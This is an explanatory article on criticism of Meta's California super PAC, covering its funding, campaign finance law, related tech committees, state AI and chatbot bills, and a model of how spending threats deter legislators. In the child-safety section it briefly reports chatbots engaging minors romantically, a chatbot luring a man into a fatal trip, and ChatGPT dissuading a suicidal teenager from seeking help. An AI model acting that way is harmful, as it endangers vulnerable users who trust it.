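# Criticism of Meta's California super PAC by legislators and AI safety advocates

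## What is Meta's California super PAC, and why did it draw criticism at once?

Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, or META California, is a super PAC that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, set up in 2025 to help elect candidates for California state office who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Meta funds META California from the company's treasury and started it with $20 million.

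News of the committee broke on August 26, 2025, when California legislators had less than three weeks left in their session and were considering several bills that would regulate Meta's products. Child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, campaign finance experts and candidates objected before the committee had backed anyone, partly because of its design and partly because of its timing. Many argued that the mere threat of such spending would deter legislators from regulating AI.

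### Founding, purpose and money

Following Politico, which broke the story, Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* named two Meta policy executives, Brian Rice (vice president of public policy) and Greg Maurer, as the likely leaders. By February 2026, *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California's Tech Policy* (Harikrishnan, 2026) described Rice as the head, so Meta's own staff run the super PAC. According to Meta's published account of its political activity, the company's head of global policy oversees all its political spending, and a board committee of independent directors oversees the policy on contributions.

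Meta presented the committee as a defence of the state's economy. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and that the committee would back candidates of either party. To win its support, candidates should advocate AI progress, leave decisions about children's safety online to parents, and advance American leadership in technology. The criterion about parents reflects Meta's support for laws that would make app stores verify a user's age and obtain a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Such laws put the first duty on the companies that run the app stores, chiefly Apple and Google, whereas most child-safety bills in Sacramento put it on the company that makes the product.

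The first reports gave the budget only as "tens of millions of dollars". The $20 million figure came later, from state filings. The date of the transfer is less certain than the amount. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, an analysis by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reprinted in Piedmont Exedra, dates the transfer to July 2025, a month before the public announcement. Harikrishnan gives only the year. A July date would fit Nguyen's (2025) report in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* that Meta had "quietly filed" to create the committee.

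The transfer made up most of what Meta spent on California politics that year. The CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra put the company's total at nearly $30 million. Meta gave more than $25 million of that to 44 committees. It also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010.

### How the law lets one company spend this much

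California limits how much individuals, companies and most committees can give to a candidate. For 2025 and 2026, the cap per election is $5,900 for a candidate for the state Senate or Assembly and $39,200 for a candidate for governor, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign finance regulator. The primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give a legislative candidate up to $11,800 over both. Federal law, by contrast, bans companies from giving to candidates for Congress or president.

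These caps do not apply to independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate, such as on television advertisements or mailed flyers, that the spender does not coordinate with any candidate's campaign. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) explains that the absence of limits has made independent expenditures a key source of political spending in the state. A committee that contributes to state candidates may accept no more than $9,800 a year from one donor, but a committee that makes no such contributions may accept any amount, so Meta could lawfully give $20 million at once.

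Meta gave the committee about 170 times as much as it gave directly to legislators. A month after the $20 million transfer, according to Piedmont Exedra's chronology, the company gave 20 sitting legislators from both parties up to $5,900 each, or at most $118,000 in total. California's voluntary spending ceiling for Assembly candidates is $784,000 for the primary and $1,373,000 for the general election. Twenty million dollars would pay for nine Assembly campaigns at that ceiling through both elections. If the committee put a quarter of its money into one district, it could outspend a candidate who spent up to the ceiling by more than two to one.

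Federal super PACs grew out of two court rulings. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment bars the government from restricting independent political spending by corporations and unions. The majority reasoned that spending not coordinated with a candidate neither corrupts the candidate nor appears to. A federal appeals court soon extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, holding that contributions to groups that only spend independently do not corrupt either, so the government may not cap them.

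*Citizens United* changed less in California than people often suppose, because state law already let corporations give to candidates within limits and spend any amount independently. But the ruling does prevent legislators who dislike META California from passing a law that caps its budget or forbids Meta to fund it. They can still require disclosure and police coordination with candidates.

Disclosure is fairly thorough. According to the FPPC's *Nov 4 Special Election Fact Sheet*, committees that raise $1 million or more primarily to support or oppose a state candidate or ballot measure must report their top contributors to the FPPC. General-purpose committees, the ordinary kind of PAC, have no such duty, but the Secretary of State's public database lists the donors to every state committee. Close to an election, committees must also report large independent expenditures within 24 hours.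 META California's donor is therefore public, and critics have not accused the committee of hiding it. But voters and legislators cannot learn from the filings which races the committee plans to enter before it enters them.

Super PACs normally pool money from several companies or rich individuals around an industry or a cause, so Meta's was unusual in having a single donor. Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Gets a Personal Political Piggy Bank With Meta Super Pac* quoted a finding by the technology site The Verge, whose campaign finance experts called it "exceedingly rare" for a company to create its own super PAC, and rarer still for a company under one person's control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds shares that carry a majority of the votes, so he can outvote all other shareholders in electing the independent directors who oversee Meta's contribution policy. That does not prove that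 he picks the candidates the PAC supports, but it gives the phrase "personal super PAC" some basis.

### Three committees that people confuse with it

Technology companies and investors funded several committees at about the same time, and news reports often confuse them. Meta is involved in three of the four below.

| Committee | Who pays | Meta's part | Races it can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Meta: $20 million | Founder and funder; Meta executives lead it | California state offices, including governor |
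| American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) | Meta: $45 million | Founder and funder; outside consultants run it | State offices in any state |
| California Leads | Meta and Google: $5 million each at the start; also SV Angel, a venture capital firm | One of three donors | California Legislature |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others: $100 million | Not among the announced backers | Federal and state offices |

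Meta announced ATEP on September 23, 2025, four weeks after announcing its California committee. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, as Axios reported in *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). The pairing let Meta approach candidates of both parties in states where it has fewer staff and allies than in California. ATEP files its accounts with the Internal Revenue Service, while META California files with the state. Both are Section 527 organisations, a tax category for groups that exist to influence elections.

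The $65 million cited in many headlines, including Harikrishnan's, is the combined total for Meta's two committees. Of that, $45 million went to the committee with a national remit, so the full sum should not be described as money for California. Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta had received $25 million of the total back by October 2026.

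Meta and Google both fund California Leads, which had more than $9.5 million on hand at the end of 2025. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) rightly lists it separately from the committees that Meta funds alone. A candidate in a legislative race who complains about "Meta's super PAC" may well mean California Leads.

Leading the Future is the group most easily confused with META California, because the two became public in the same week with similar aims. Its chief backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that they are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws, and also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as backers. Conway founded SV Angel, so his circle supports both Leading the Future and California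 Leads. Leading the Future chose California, New York, Illinois and Ohio as its first four states.

Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, openly hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the US Senate in California, and Porter lost the primary. Whether or not the advertisements decided the race, legislators who heard in August 2025 that two new technology super PACs were coming to California had a recent local example of what such a committee could do to a candidate its donors disliked.

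### Sacramento in the late summer of 2025

The companies turned to the states because an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. States therefore stayed free to regulate AI, and Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* counted more than 1,000 proposals in state legislatures that year. More than 50 of them were in California, where Democrats hold a supermajority and many leading AI companies are based.

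Four California bills recur throughout the dispute. The oldest was already dead when Meta announced its committee, but it explains the industry's alarm.

**SB 1047** was a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to test whether the models could cause catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, and to be able to shut them down. LAist reported that Google and other large technology companies loudly opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

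**SB 53**, Wiener's second attempt, in 2025, has narrower requirements. It makes large AI developers publish their safety and security protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers at those companies. The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision when Meta launched ATEP in late September 2025, according to Built In's *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*.

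**AB 1064**, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or engage a child in sexual talk. Companion chatbots are programs that simulate a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner.

**SB 243** covered the same products but placed lighter requirements on their operators. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person, keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and periodically remind children to take a break. Late amendments narrowed the bill, and several child-safety groups withdrew their support.

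Meta had a direct stake in the three pending bills. SB 53 would apply to it as a developer of large AI models, and the other two would apply to the chatbot characters on its social media apps. Legislators had until mid-September to pass the bills, and Newsom had until mid-October to sign or veto them. All 80 Assembly seats and half of the 40 Senate seats would be on the ballot in 2026, with the primary in June. A member who voted on AB 1064 in September 2025 and ran again could therefore face voters within nine months. META California would enter 2026 with $19.7 million of its $20 million unspent.

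## What did the critics say, and how did Meta answer?

Critics began objecting to META California on the day the news broke, and most of those who criticized the committee itself had done so by the end of September 2025. More criticism followed in February and March 2026, after reporters found how much Meta had put into its two committees. META California had spent almost nothing by the end of 2025, so the first critics had no advertisements to attack. They objected to Meta's record with children and Mark Zuckerberg's power over the money, and accused the company of spending against the public's wishes. Meta seldom answered critics directly. It gave reporters a few general statements, which addressed some of the objections better than others.

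### Child safety

Demand Progress, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the federal moratorium on state AI laws, responded within hours with *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* (2025). In it, the group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said that technology companies were "spending millions to support candidates who will let them keep doing this". She was referring to three cases then in the news. Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and that a flirtatious Meta chatbot had lured a stroke victim into a trip to New York that ended in his death. The New York Times had reported on a suicidal teenager whom ChatGPT, in Peterson-Cassin's words, dissuaded from seeking help. The last case involves OpenAI, whose president backs Leading the Future, which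 Peterson-Cassin was attacking along with Meta's committee.

Peterson-Cassin's second statement, Demand Progress' *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors* (2026), dealt only with Meta. She issued it on February 2, the day Politico reported the $65 million total for Meta's two committees. By then Reuters had reported on messages in which Meta employees warned that Zuckerberg "had rejected creating parental controls for the chatbots" and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18. Peterson-Cassin accused Zuckerberg of letting chatbots flirt with minors and then paying to fight the state laws that could stop it.

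Meta's answer on children was that parents should decide. Its spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios in September 2025 that ATEP, the second committee, would promote "putting parents in charge" of how their children experience apps and AI, according to TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. Meta had already listed the same principle among META California's aims. Holland was describing the committee's platform rather than replying to Demand Progress, and the principle does not address what Meta's guidelines had allowed. It also depends on parents having controls, and if the employees' messages were accurate, Zuckerberg had rejected those controls for the product that worried parents most. The later Reuters report is therefore the more awkward one for Meta's defence.

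In its newsletter *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* (about September 30, 2025), the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, described Meta's ATEP as "meant explicitly to target bills like these", with AB 1064 as the chief example. Meta had not said this explicitly. When Wolffe asked about the bills on Newsom's desk for *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*, Holland would not say whether the company opposed any of them. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found that Meta had listed AB 1064 among the bills on which it lobbied, so the company plainly had an interest in it.

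On September 23, the day Meta launched ATEP, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, Sacha Haworth, held a news conference to urge Newsom to sign AB 1064. "How many Super PACs does one industry need?" she asked. Several young women from a Sacramento suburb also spoke. Soraya Johnson, a Stanford student, said boys on her high school debate team had made sexualised deepfake videos of her, an issue unrelated to AB 1064. Aleeza Siddique, still at the same school, spoke about a problem relevant to the bill, saying she had seen friends become addicted to chatbots and talk about them as if they were people.

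The best-known children's groups focused on the bills and appear to have made no public statement about META California itself. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quoted James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, which rates media for families and lobbies on children's issues. Steyer, talking about lobbying, called AB 1064 "the bill that matters". Julie Scelfo, who founded the parents' group Mothers Against Media Addiction, was also talking about lobbying when she blamed "disappointing and typical dirty tricks" by technology groups for the weakening of SB 243.

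Steyer did criticize Meta by name in 2026, over its conduct in court. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Reaction to Recent Lawsuits* (2026), he noted that juries in California and New Mexico had found the company liable for harming children and that more than 2,000 other lawsuits were pending. When Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement that August, he attributed its decision partly to evidence emerging at trial and partly to pending California legislation, in *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026). The verdicts support the complaint that Meta's products have harmed children, but they don't establish why the company formed a political committee. The lawsuits Steyer discussed alleged addictive design, whereas Demand Progress had complained about chatbots.

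### Zuckerberg's control of the money

Campaign finance experts were more concerned with who would direct the spending than with chatbots. Rick Hasen, a professor of election law at UCLA, told Nguyen in September 2025 that the committee let Zuckerberg spend "the company's money on his political choices". Hasen said no single person at Google could dictate such a decision. (Google's two founders have long held a majority of the votes together, but neither holds a majority alone.) Hasen found it interesting that Zuckerberg had gone through the company when he could easily have paid for a super PAC himself.

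Saurav Ghosh, who directs federal campaign finance reform at the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, said Meta was free to bring in partners but would then give up the control it had over the super PAC as its sole funder.

The source of the money mattered more to Hasen than the amount. Elon Musk spent over $235 million on Republican candidates in 2024, nearly twelve times META California's budget, but it was his own money and he owed shareholders no explanation. Zuckerberg was spending money that belongs to all of Meta's shareholders, most of whom cannot outvote him. The cryptocurrency committees of 2024 also used corporate money, but several companies funded them and the whole industry stood to benefit. Likewise, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and two other companies, all direct competitors, jointly spent more than $180 million on a 2020 California ballot measure about their drivers' employment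 status.

Meta told Fox Business that it was following a trend and that its committee was in line with what Andreessen Horowitz, Airbnb and Uber had done. The comparisons with Airbnb and Uber are fair. Airbnb had set up its own super PAC for New York City's 2025 mayoral election, and Uber has several around the country, including one in California. Andreessen Horowitz is a poor match because it belongs to a coalition. Nguyen answered that neither Airbnb nor Uber had anything like Meta's wealth or faced so many competitors with a stake in the same laws.

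Nguyen also suggested that Meta could attack a candidate who favoured AI but whose policies would help a rival firm. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, thought that Meta might want rules that suited its own strategy, especially if it kept releasing its models openly. AI companies disagree about regulation. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI argued to Newsom that AI developers should have to meet only federal standards. But nobody produced evidence that Meta planned to use META California against a rival's allies. Meta's partnership with Google in California Leads is some evidence against such a plan, since the two companies compete in both AI and advertising.

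Haworth and Kasten guessed that Meta was isolated because the backers of Leading the Future did not want Zuckerberg, who had spent the summer trying to hire researchers away from other AI companies with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading the Future did not respond when Nguyen asked whether it had invited Meta. Meta had acted largely on its own before. In 2022 it was the main funder of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that opposed antitrust bills in Congress.

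Hasen also pointed out that Zuckerberg could use the committee for more than AI. It could spend on the governor's race or on ballot measures, including the one on redrawing California's congressional districts that voters would decide in November 2025. META California spent too little that year to have played much part in the redistricting campaign.

Meta did not tell Nguyen who would have the final say over which candidates to back, saying it would work that out once the committee was running. It also left open whether it would promote those candidates on its own social media products. That possibility deserved more attention than it received, since Airbnb and Uber have no comparable way to reach voters. In his statement to Nguyen, Brian Rice discussed innovation and jobs but did not mention Zuckerberg.

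### Money against public opinion

Other critics argued that the companies needed to spend so much because voters disagreed with them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI, wrote an opinion piece for Capitol Weekly in late September 2025 titled *Big Tech’s $200M AI power grab is bad for California—and America*. He wrote that large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents distrust technology executives and that three-quarters of Americans think the industry has too much power. He told legislators that "money is not a mandate" and warned that siding with Silicon Valley carried political risks too. The $200 million in his headline included META California's $20 million, as well as money from Leading the Future and ATEP.

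Steinhauser's figures concern trust, and trust in an industry's leaders is a rough guide to what voters want from a bill. A parent could distrust Zuckerberg and still think AB 1064 badly drafted. The electoral risk also did not materialise in most of the contests where the industry spent heavily. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that almost all the legislative candidates favoured by new tech-backed committees won, despite voters' broad distrust of AI and billionaires. That report focused on committees other than META California.

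Catherine Bracy and Sean McMorris discussed the same theme in the CalMatters analysis of technology companies' political spending in March 2026. They were discussing the $39 million that AI and cryptocurrency companies had spent on California politics in 2025, about half of which was Meta's transfer to META California. Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, saw the scale of the spending as a sign of weakness. She said that the companies were "on the wrong side of history" and that people did not like them very much. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy that year, about a hundredth of what Meta gave its committee. Bracy also believed that such a large political fund frightens legislators who are not its targets.

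McMorris works for Common Cause California, which campaigns for transparency in government. He said companies were spending because California was only beginning to regulate AI, so they had the most to gain by shaping the rules early. He acknowledged that money does not always win, but said "even when they lose, they're still, to some degree, buying influence". That may be true, but it is hard to test. If wins and losses both count as influence, judging its size would require evidence of changed votes or weakened bills.

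Jim Ross, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 California campaigns, told the same reporters that $39 million is "not a huge amount of money" in statewide politics. But that sum put the technology companies level with the oil and gas industry, which spent almost $34 million on lobbying and $5.3 million on campaign contributions in the same year. Ross thought the motive was ordinary, because businesses spend more when a government is considering regulating them.

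Meta told CalMatters that the money was meant to help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Its statement mentioned neither public opinion nor AI, which had dominated the company's announcement seven months earlier. The industry's wider defence, as Johnson and Kimelman described it, is that technology companies advocate for themselves like any other interest group. This answers Bracy and McMorris better than anything Meta itself said, because labour unions and oil companies also pay for independent campaigns, and nobody expects them to back only popular causes. It is a weaker answer to Hasen, who objected that one voter can decide what this particular interest group does.

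### What legislators said

Legislators said much less about META California than the advocates did. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, appears to have made no public statement about the committee itself. He came closest in an interview with Zeff (2025), *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Zeff asked whether he felt pressure from "the large AI PACs that have formed in recent months", a description that covers both META California and Leading the Future. Wiener called them "another symptom of Citizens United" and said that very wealthy companies could put endless resources into such groups to "try to intimidate elected officials". He accepted that they had every legal right to do so. He said that various groups had spent millions trying to defeat him and that the prospect had "never really impacted how I approach policy".

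Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1064, told Lima-Strong in September 2025 that no opponent had ever before brought in new lobbyists "at the last minute to try to fight me". At a conference in Sacramento the following February, she said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk". In fact, the bill did reach Newsom, who vetoed it. Daily Journal could not confirm her figure but found that lobbying by both Meta and Google had jumped in the second half of 2025.

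Meta reported spending $219,800 on lobbying in the first six months of 2025 and at least $4.6 million for the whole year. If both figures count the same kinds of payment, about 95% of the total fell in the second half, when legislators passed the chatbot bills and Newsom decided on them. Bauer-Kahan's complaint therefore has good support, but it concerns money spent lobbying sitting legislators, whereas META California exists to influence who gets elected.

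Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, has also criticised the industry without addressing this committee. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he said he was "disgusted" by what he called Big Tech's latest attempt to limit regulation of dangerous chatbots. He was referring to an OpenAI ballot initiative that he said would write SB 243's protections into the state constitution and make them very hard to strengthen. He had been conciliatory during the fight over SB 243, telling Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a legislature to pass the bill and a governor to sign it.

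In 2025 Meta also made 34 payments, totaling $1,245,000, to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom and legislators of both parties. Google made one such payment, of $10,000, at Wiener's request. California law allows these "behested payments" and requires officials to disclose them. A spokesperson for Newsom said that they do not influence state decisions. Legislators may have said little about META California because of these payments, because they feared the committee, or because they were indifferent to a fund that had not yet entered a race. Complaints about particular campaigns came mostly in 2026, from candidates whom tech-funded committees had opposed.

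### Meta's case for the committee

Rice said that California is home to many of the leading AI companies and that its economy has an outsized effect on American growth and jobs, but that regulation by Sacramento could "block AI progress, and put California's technology leadership at risk". A study that Fox Business cited put the industry's contribution at nearly $1 trillion in 2022, or 30% of the state's economy. Newsom signed 16 AI-related bills in 2024, by his office's count, but Rice offered no example of a company or product that those laws had driven away. When Fox Business asked Newsom's office about the committee, a spokesperson did not criticize it, and said only that California had not come to lead the country in innovation by "turning its back on new technology" and that the governor wanted growth with appropriate guardrails.

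Meta's promise to back candidates of either party is consistent with its direct gifts to legislators of both parties in 2025. But Meta gave up little by making it, because Democrats hold a supermajority in the legislature and a committee that supported only Republicans could hardly change the law.

Meta's most substantial complaint concerned the quality of the bills. Holland told Wolffe in September 2025 that states had proposed many poorly crafted bills that would stifle innovation. By February 2026, the company was complaining about a flood of overly burdensome state bills, according to AllSides' summary of Politico's reporting, *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Because Holland would not discuss individual bills, legislators could not answer her or amend the passages she disliked.

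Meta had been more forthcoming in 2024, when it wrote to Wiener about SB 1047. It said that the bill called for kinds of safety testing for which no benchmarks existed, and that it would discourage small businesses and startups from competing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener disputed the point about small businesses.

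In 2025 trade associations made the detailed case instead. An official of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told Lima-Strong that AB 1064 relied on subjective standards, such as a rule against chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, and that these would invite a wave of lawsuits. The head of Chamber of Progress, another association, argued that the bill defined companion chatbots so broadly that it would cover most AI tools, including educational ones. Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message, writing that such broad restrictions could amount to "a total ban" on AI use by minors. The complaint about drafting was therefore more than a pretext, at least for AB 1064, since Newsom came to share it and he signed other AI bills.

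Meta's position on SB 53 is the least clear. Its lobbyists had targeted the bill earlier in 2025, according to an August TechCrunch report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. On September 23, the day the company launched ATEP, its spokesperson Jim Cullinan told Zeff that Meta supports regulation that balances guardrails with innovation. "SB 53 is a step in that direction," he said, though he thought it could be improved.

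Observers disagreed about how hard the industry had fought the bill. The Tech Oversight Project wrote that it had survived "fierce opposition from Big Tech lobbyists". Wiener, who had done the negotiating, said that some large AI developers did not support SB 53 but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047. He thought this was because SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harm, whereas SB 53 mainly required them to disclose information. Meta may have softened its position for the same reason, or because the legislature had already passed the bill and a signature looked likely. Either way, Cullinan's remark contradicts Steinhauser's claim that the companies wanted officials to oppose AI safeguards "of any kind". The remark also came too late to hurt Meta's interests, since Newsom signed SB 53 six days later.

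## Does the threat of spending deter legislators from regulating AI?

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the fullest case that META California would deter legislators. She told Nguyen that legislators feared a company giving "hundreds of millions of dollars to help your opponent win", not advertisements praising Facebook. META California had $20 million. By her argument, Meta can deter legislators without persuading voters or spending any of the money, because they will vote cautiously if they believe that supporting a bill could bring the money into their districts.

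Haworth thought the timing made the threat worse. Members learned of the new super PACs in the last weeks of the session, when lobbyists were meeting them several times a day, and she said the announcement was "designed for maximum intimidation". She believed it was also aimed at Governor Newsom, who could not run for governor again but might run for president, and she warned that what he did now would affect him later. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity described the fear among legislators as a "chilling effect".

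The threat can deter a legislator only if she thinks the committee could unseat her, knows which votes would provoke it, and fears it more than she fears voters who want the bill. Meta's spokesperson would not say which bills the company opposed, which left the second condition unclear. Good evidence of deterrence would be members softening or dropping bills after August 26, 2025, without another obvious reason. Evidence against it would be members passing tougher bills while the committee had money to spend, or members who were about to face voters behaving no differently from those who were not. Deterrence would be much harder to measure if it kept members from introducing bills at all.

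### The iceberg model

Economists have a formal version of Haworth's argument. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) tries to explain why American interest groups give politicians so little compared with what they seem to get back. The sugar industry, for example, gained over $1 billion in 1998 from federal subsidies and trade protection, but contributed only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Earlier models mostly treated a contribution as a deal between a donor and the candidate who receives it. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a candidate may also grant a favour to keep the donor from funding her opponent.

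In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates for her support, and would give $10,000 to her opponent if she refused. Refusing would cost her $2,000 and hand her opponent $10,000, so the group gets as much support from her as $12,000 would buy in an ordinary deal. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, because if he refuses, the stronger candidate gets $10,000 instead of $2,000, a difference of $8,000. The group therefore has $20,000 worth of influence in total, but only $2,000 appears in spending records.

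In a close race, the group may not have to pay anything. Suppose M is the most it can give to a candidate's opponent, and measure a favour by the campaign money she would need to win back the votes it loses her. If she refuses, the group gives M to her opponent, so she will grant any favour that measures up to M. Her opponent will do the same, and neither receives any money. In a lopsided race, the group does better to pay the likely winner M and threaten to give M to the other candidate if she refuses, which gets it a favour of up to 2M.

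Legal limits on contributions also limit how much a group can threaten to give. The federal committees that Chamon and Kaplan studied could give each candidate at most $10,000 over a primary and a general election, but they note that this cap does not apply to independent expenditures, so a super PAC can threaten to spend everything it has. In this model, META California gives Meta far more influence than its capped gifts to individual legislators do.

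The model assumes that the group will carry out its threat, which suggests that the threat should fail when legislators doubt this. Punishing a legislator after she has voted costs money and cannot change the vote, so a group needs a reputation for following through. META California had no such reputation in August 2025, though legislators could remember what the cryptocurrency industry had spent against Katie Porter.

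META California also cannot afford a large campaign against every legislator who supports a bill. Suppose a $1 million campaign would lower an Assembly member's vote share by three percentage points, and opposing a popular chatbot bill would lower it by one. If she expects to be targeted for supporting the bill, she would lose less by opposing it. But the PAC had $19.7 million at the start of 2026, enough for 19 such campaigns. If 60 members vote for the bill and the PAC picks its targets at random, her chance of being one is about a third and her expected loss is just under one point, so she would do slightly better to vote for it. The threat should therefore work best on a bill's author, or on a few members who could stop it in committee, and worst in a floor vote on a bill that most members expect to pass.

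Voters matter too. If they come to mind a favour twice as much, the same threat buys a favour half as large.

Chamon and Kaplan tested their model on contributions to candidates for the US House of Representatives from 1984 to 1990. As they predicted, committees that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. Those patterns fit the theory, but the test did not examine whether legislators changed their votes under threat. Much of the older research did examine votes, and Chamon and Kaplan report that a large share of those studies found no statistically significant effect of contributions. That research measured money that donors had given, so it could easily have missed the effect of a threat that nobody had to carry out.

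### The 2025 bills

SB 53 was the first test of whether the super PAC would deter legislators. On August 27, the day after news of the PAC broke, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Scott Wiener was negotiating with technology companies over the bill before a vote that Friday in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The threat should have been strongest there, because a handful of members could have stopped the bill. They let it through, the legislature passed it, and Newsom signed it 34 days after the PAC's launch.

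Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions in SB 53 after industry lobbying. But Meta's lobbyists were already working on the bill before the public knew of the super PAC, so these concessions are weak evidence that its announcement deterred legislators.

SB 243 fits Haworth's account better, because legislators weakened it in the last days of the session. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that one advocacy group objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers and to later compliance deadlines. Haworth told Wolffe that these were "industry-led changes". Yet Newsom's office had also been consulted on the amendments, and two trade associations came to favour SB 243 as a milder alternative to AB 1064. Steve Padilla, the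 author of SB 243, therefore had an ordinary reason to compromise, which was to get a bill signed. The final law still lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Legislators also narrowed AB 1064 before passing it. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the Senate removed several provisions that had drawn opposition and confined the bill to companion chatbots. The bill's supporters gave another reason, saying that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had accepted amendments because of the state's budget problems. The narrowed bill was still strict enough for the industry to keep fighting it.

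Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, the deadline for him to sign or veto bills. He called the interactions the bill was meant to prevent "abhorrent", but argued that it might lead companies to bar minors from chatbots altogether, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. He pointed to the protections in SB 243, which he had signed, and promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

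Supporters of AB 1064 blamed the industry for the bill's defeat. Bauer-Kahan said that Newsom had sided with Big Tech over bereaved families, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom's reasoning closely followed the argument of the bill's opponents, who had told legislators that AB 1064 "effectively BANS" anyone under 18 from using general-purpose AI.

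Even so, the legislature passed all three bills within three weeks of the launch. The only outright defeat was Newsom's veto of one of them, and META California could not oppose him in 2026 because term limits kept him off the ballot. A state committee could not spend against him in a presidential race either, although Meta could pay for a federal committee to do so. In the same weeks, he signed another Bauer-Kahan bill, which requires tobacco-style warning labels on social media, Meta's main business.

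### The 2026 session

In 2026, the legislature returned to the subject of AB 1064 and passed a more detailed bill. An election was approaching, so if the money deterred legislators, the effect should have been clearest that year.

Padilla's SB 1119 is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT. Its origins help explain why it succeeded. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had been on opposite sides of the chatbot debate, proposed a joint ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Other child-safety groups objected and wanted the legislature to handle the matter, and the two sponsors dropped the measure. Padilla then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, and Bauer-Kahan did the same in a parallel bill.

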